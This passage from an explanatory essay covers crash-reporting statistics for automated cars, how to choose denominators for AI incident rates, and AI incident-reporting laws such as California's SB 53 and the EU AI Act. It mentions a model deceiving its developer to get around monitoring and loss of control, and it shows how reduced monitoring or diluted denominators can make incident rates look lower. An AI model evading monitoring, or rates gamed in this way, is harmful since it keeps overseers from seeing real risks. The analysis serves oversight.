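A company can report only the crashes it knows about. A robotaxi operator monitors each car with cameras and staff. A carmaker may learn of a crash from data the car sends automatically, or only if the owner complains. In NHTSA's first data release, in 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 reported crashes involving driver assistance. Tesla's cars could send crash data to the company, unlike many other makers' cars. NHTSA warned against using the totals to compare manufacturers, partly for this reason and partly because it did not know how many miles each company's cars had driven with the system on.

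An amendment that took effect in June 2025 narrowed the order. Until then, companies had to report a driver-assistance crash if a vehicle had to be towed, even if the crash met no other criterion. Now they have to report one only if someone died or went to a hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, companies no longer have to report minor crashes that cause no injury and no more than $1,000 of property damage.

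The narrower rule lowers the count even if the number of crashes stays the same. NHTSA had sensible reasons to drop minor cases, which take time to report and may reveal little about safety. Anyone comparing 2026 with 2024 should first remove the tow-only crashes from the earlier year. This is possible because the original reports recorded whether a vehicle was towed.

### Comparing automated cars with human drivers

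Robotaxi companies have to report even fairly small crashes, while many human drivers exchange phone numbers and never call the police. Comparing reported crashes directly would therefore make automated cars look worse than they are. NHTSA researchers have estimated that police receive no report of about 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries.

If police record 2 injury crashes per million miles of human driving, and those are only 68% of the injury crashes that happen, the corrected rate is 2 ÷ 0.68, or about 2.9. A robotaxi fleet with 2 injury crashes per million miles, all reported, would look no safer than human drivers before the correction and 32% safer after it. For a fleet with 0.4, the correction would increase the safety advantage only from 80% to 86%.

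Waymo's researchers apply this correction to injury crashes but not to the most serious ones, which police rarely miss. The correction is uncertain because it comes largely from a telephone survey that asked drivers about crashes they had not reported. It is also a national average, and drivers in San Francisco may call the police more or less often than drivers elsewhere. If police knew of 80% of injury crashes instead of 68%, the fleet with 2 crashes per million miles would be only 20% safer than human drivers.

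Insurance claims data don't depend on police records. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles of driverless travel and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. People don't claim for every crash either, and they may be more likely to claim against a large company than against another driver. That would make the driverless cars look worse, so it cannot explain why they had fewer claims. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, but differences this large are unlikely to come from reporting alone.

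### Incidents per what?

Crash studies divide crashes by miles driven, so a growing fleet does not look more dangerous just because it drives more. Other AI systems have no agreed measure of use to divide by. Suppose a developer doubles its number of users, and its agents do the same number of tasks but spend twice as long on each. Incidents per hour of activity stay the same, while monitoring coverage rises from 20% to 100%.

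| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happen | 50 | 100 | |
| Incidents found | 10 | 100 | 10 times as many |
| Found per million users (0.5 million, then 1 million) | 20 | 100 | 5 times as many |
| Found per million tasks (10 million in both years) | 1 | 10 | 10 times as many |
| Found per million hours of activity (1 million, then 2 million) | 10 | 50 | 5 times as many |
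| Found per million monitored hours (0.2 million, then 2 million) | 50 | 50 | none |

Only the last rate shows that an hour of activity is as dangerous as before. In the rate per task, a quick question counts as much as a day's work, although the test runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. The number of incidents still matters to potential victims, who now face twice as many.

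A developer could lower the rate of incidents per monitored hour by adding hours in which little can go wrong, such as those spent answering customers' requests for recipes. Anthropic's two searches show how large the effect can be. Three incidents in 141,006 test runs is about 2 per 100,000. Four incidents in 481 million records is less than 1 per 100 million, more than 2,500 times lower, even though the second search covered one more incident. The units also differ, since the larger set includes logs from agents that worked on parts of a task. Anthropic did not present either figure as a safety rate, but a company that wanted a reassuring number could divide by the larger total. Publishing separate rates for cybersecurity tests, coding agents and ordinary chat would make this harder.

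### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's internal parameters, tampers with them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes harm;
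- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. None of the public accounts of the 2026 break-ins mentions a death or an injury, so most of those events probably fall outside the definition. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the reports it receives. That summary could list no incidents even for a year with break-ins like those in 2026.

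The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly, to include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. Companies that supply high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or medical devices, will generally have 15 days to report one after learning of it. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

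In both places, the reporting deadline is counted from when the company learns of the incident. A company that checks fewer logs will learn of fewer incidents and have to file fewer reports, without missing a deadline. As with workplace injuries, the organization being judged also keeps the records.

Neither law requires companies to reduce incidents by a stated percentage, and neither does NHTSA's order, so no company can yet have met such a legal target by monitoring less. That could change if, for example, a regulator told developers to halve serious incidents by 2030. By the detection formula, a developer that had prevented 20% of them could appear to reach the target if its detection fraction fell by 37.5%. The fraction could fall without any decision to look less, if the activity of the developer's models grew faster than its monitoring.
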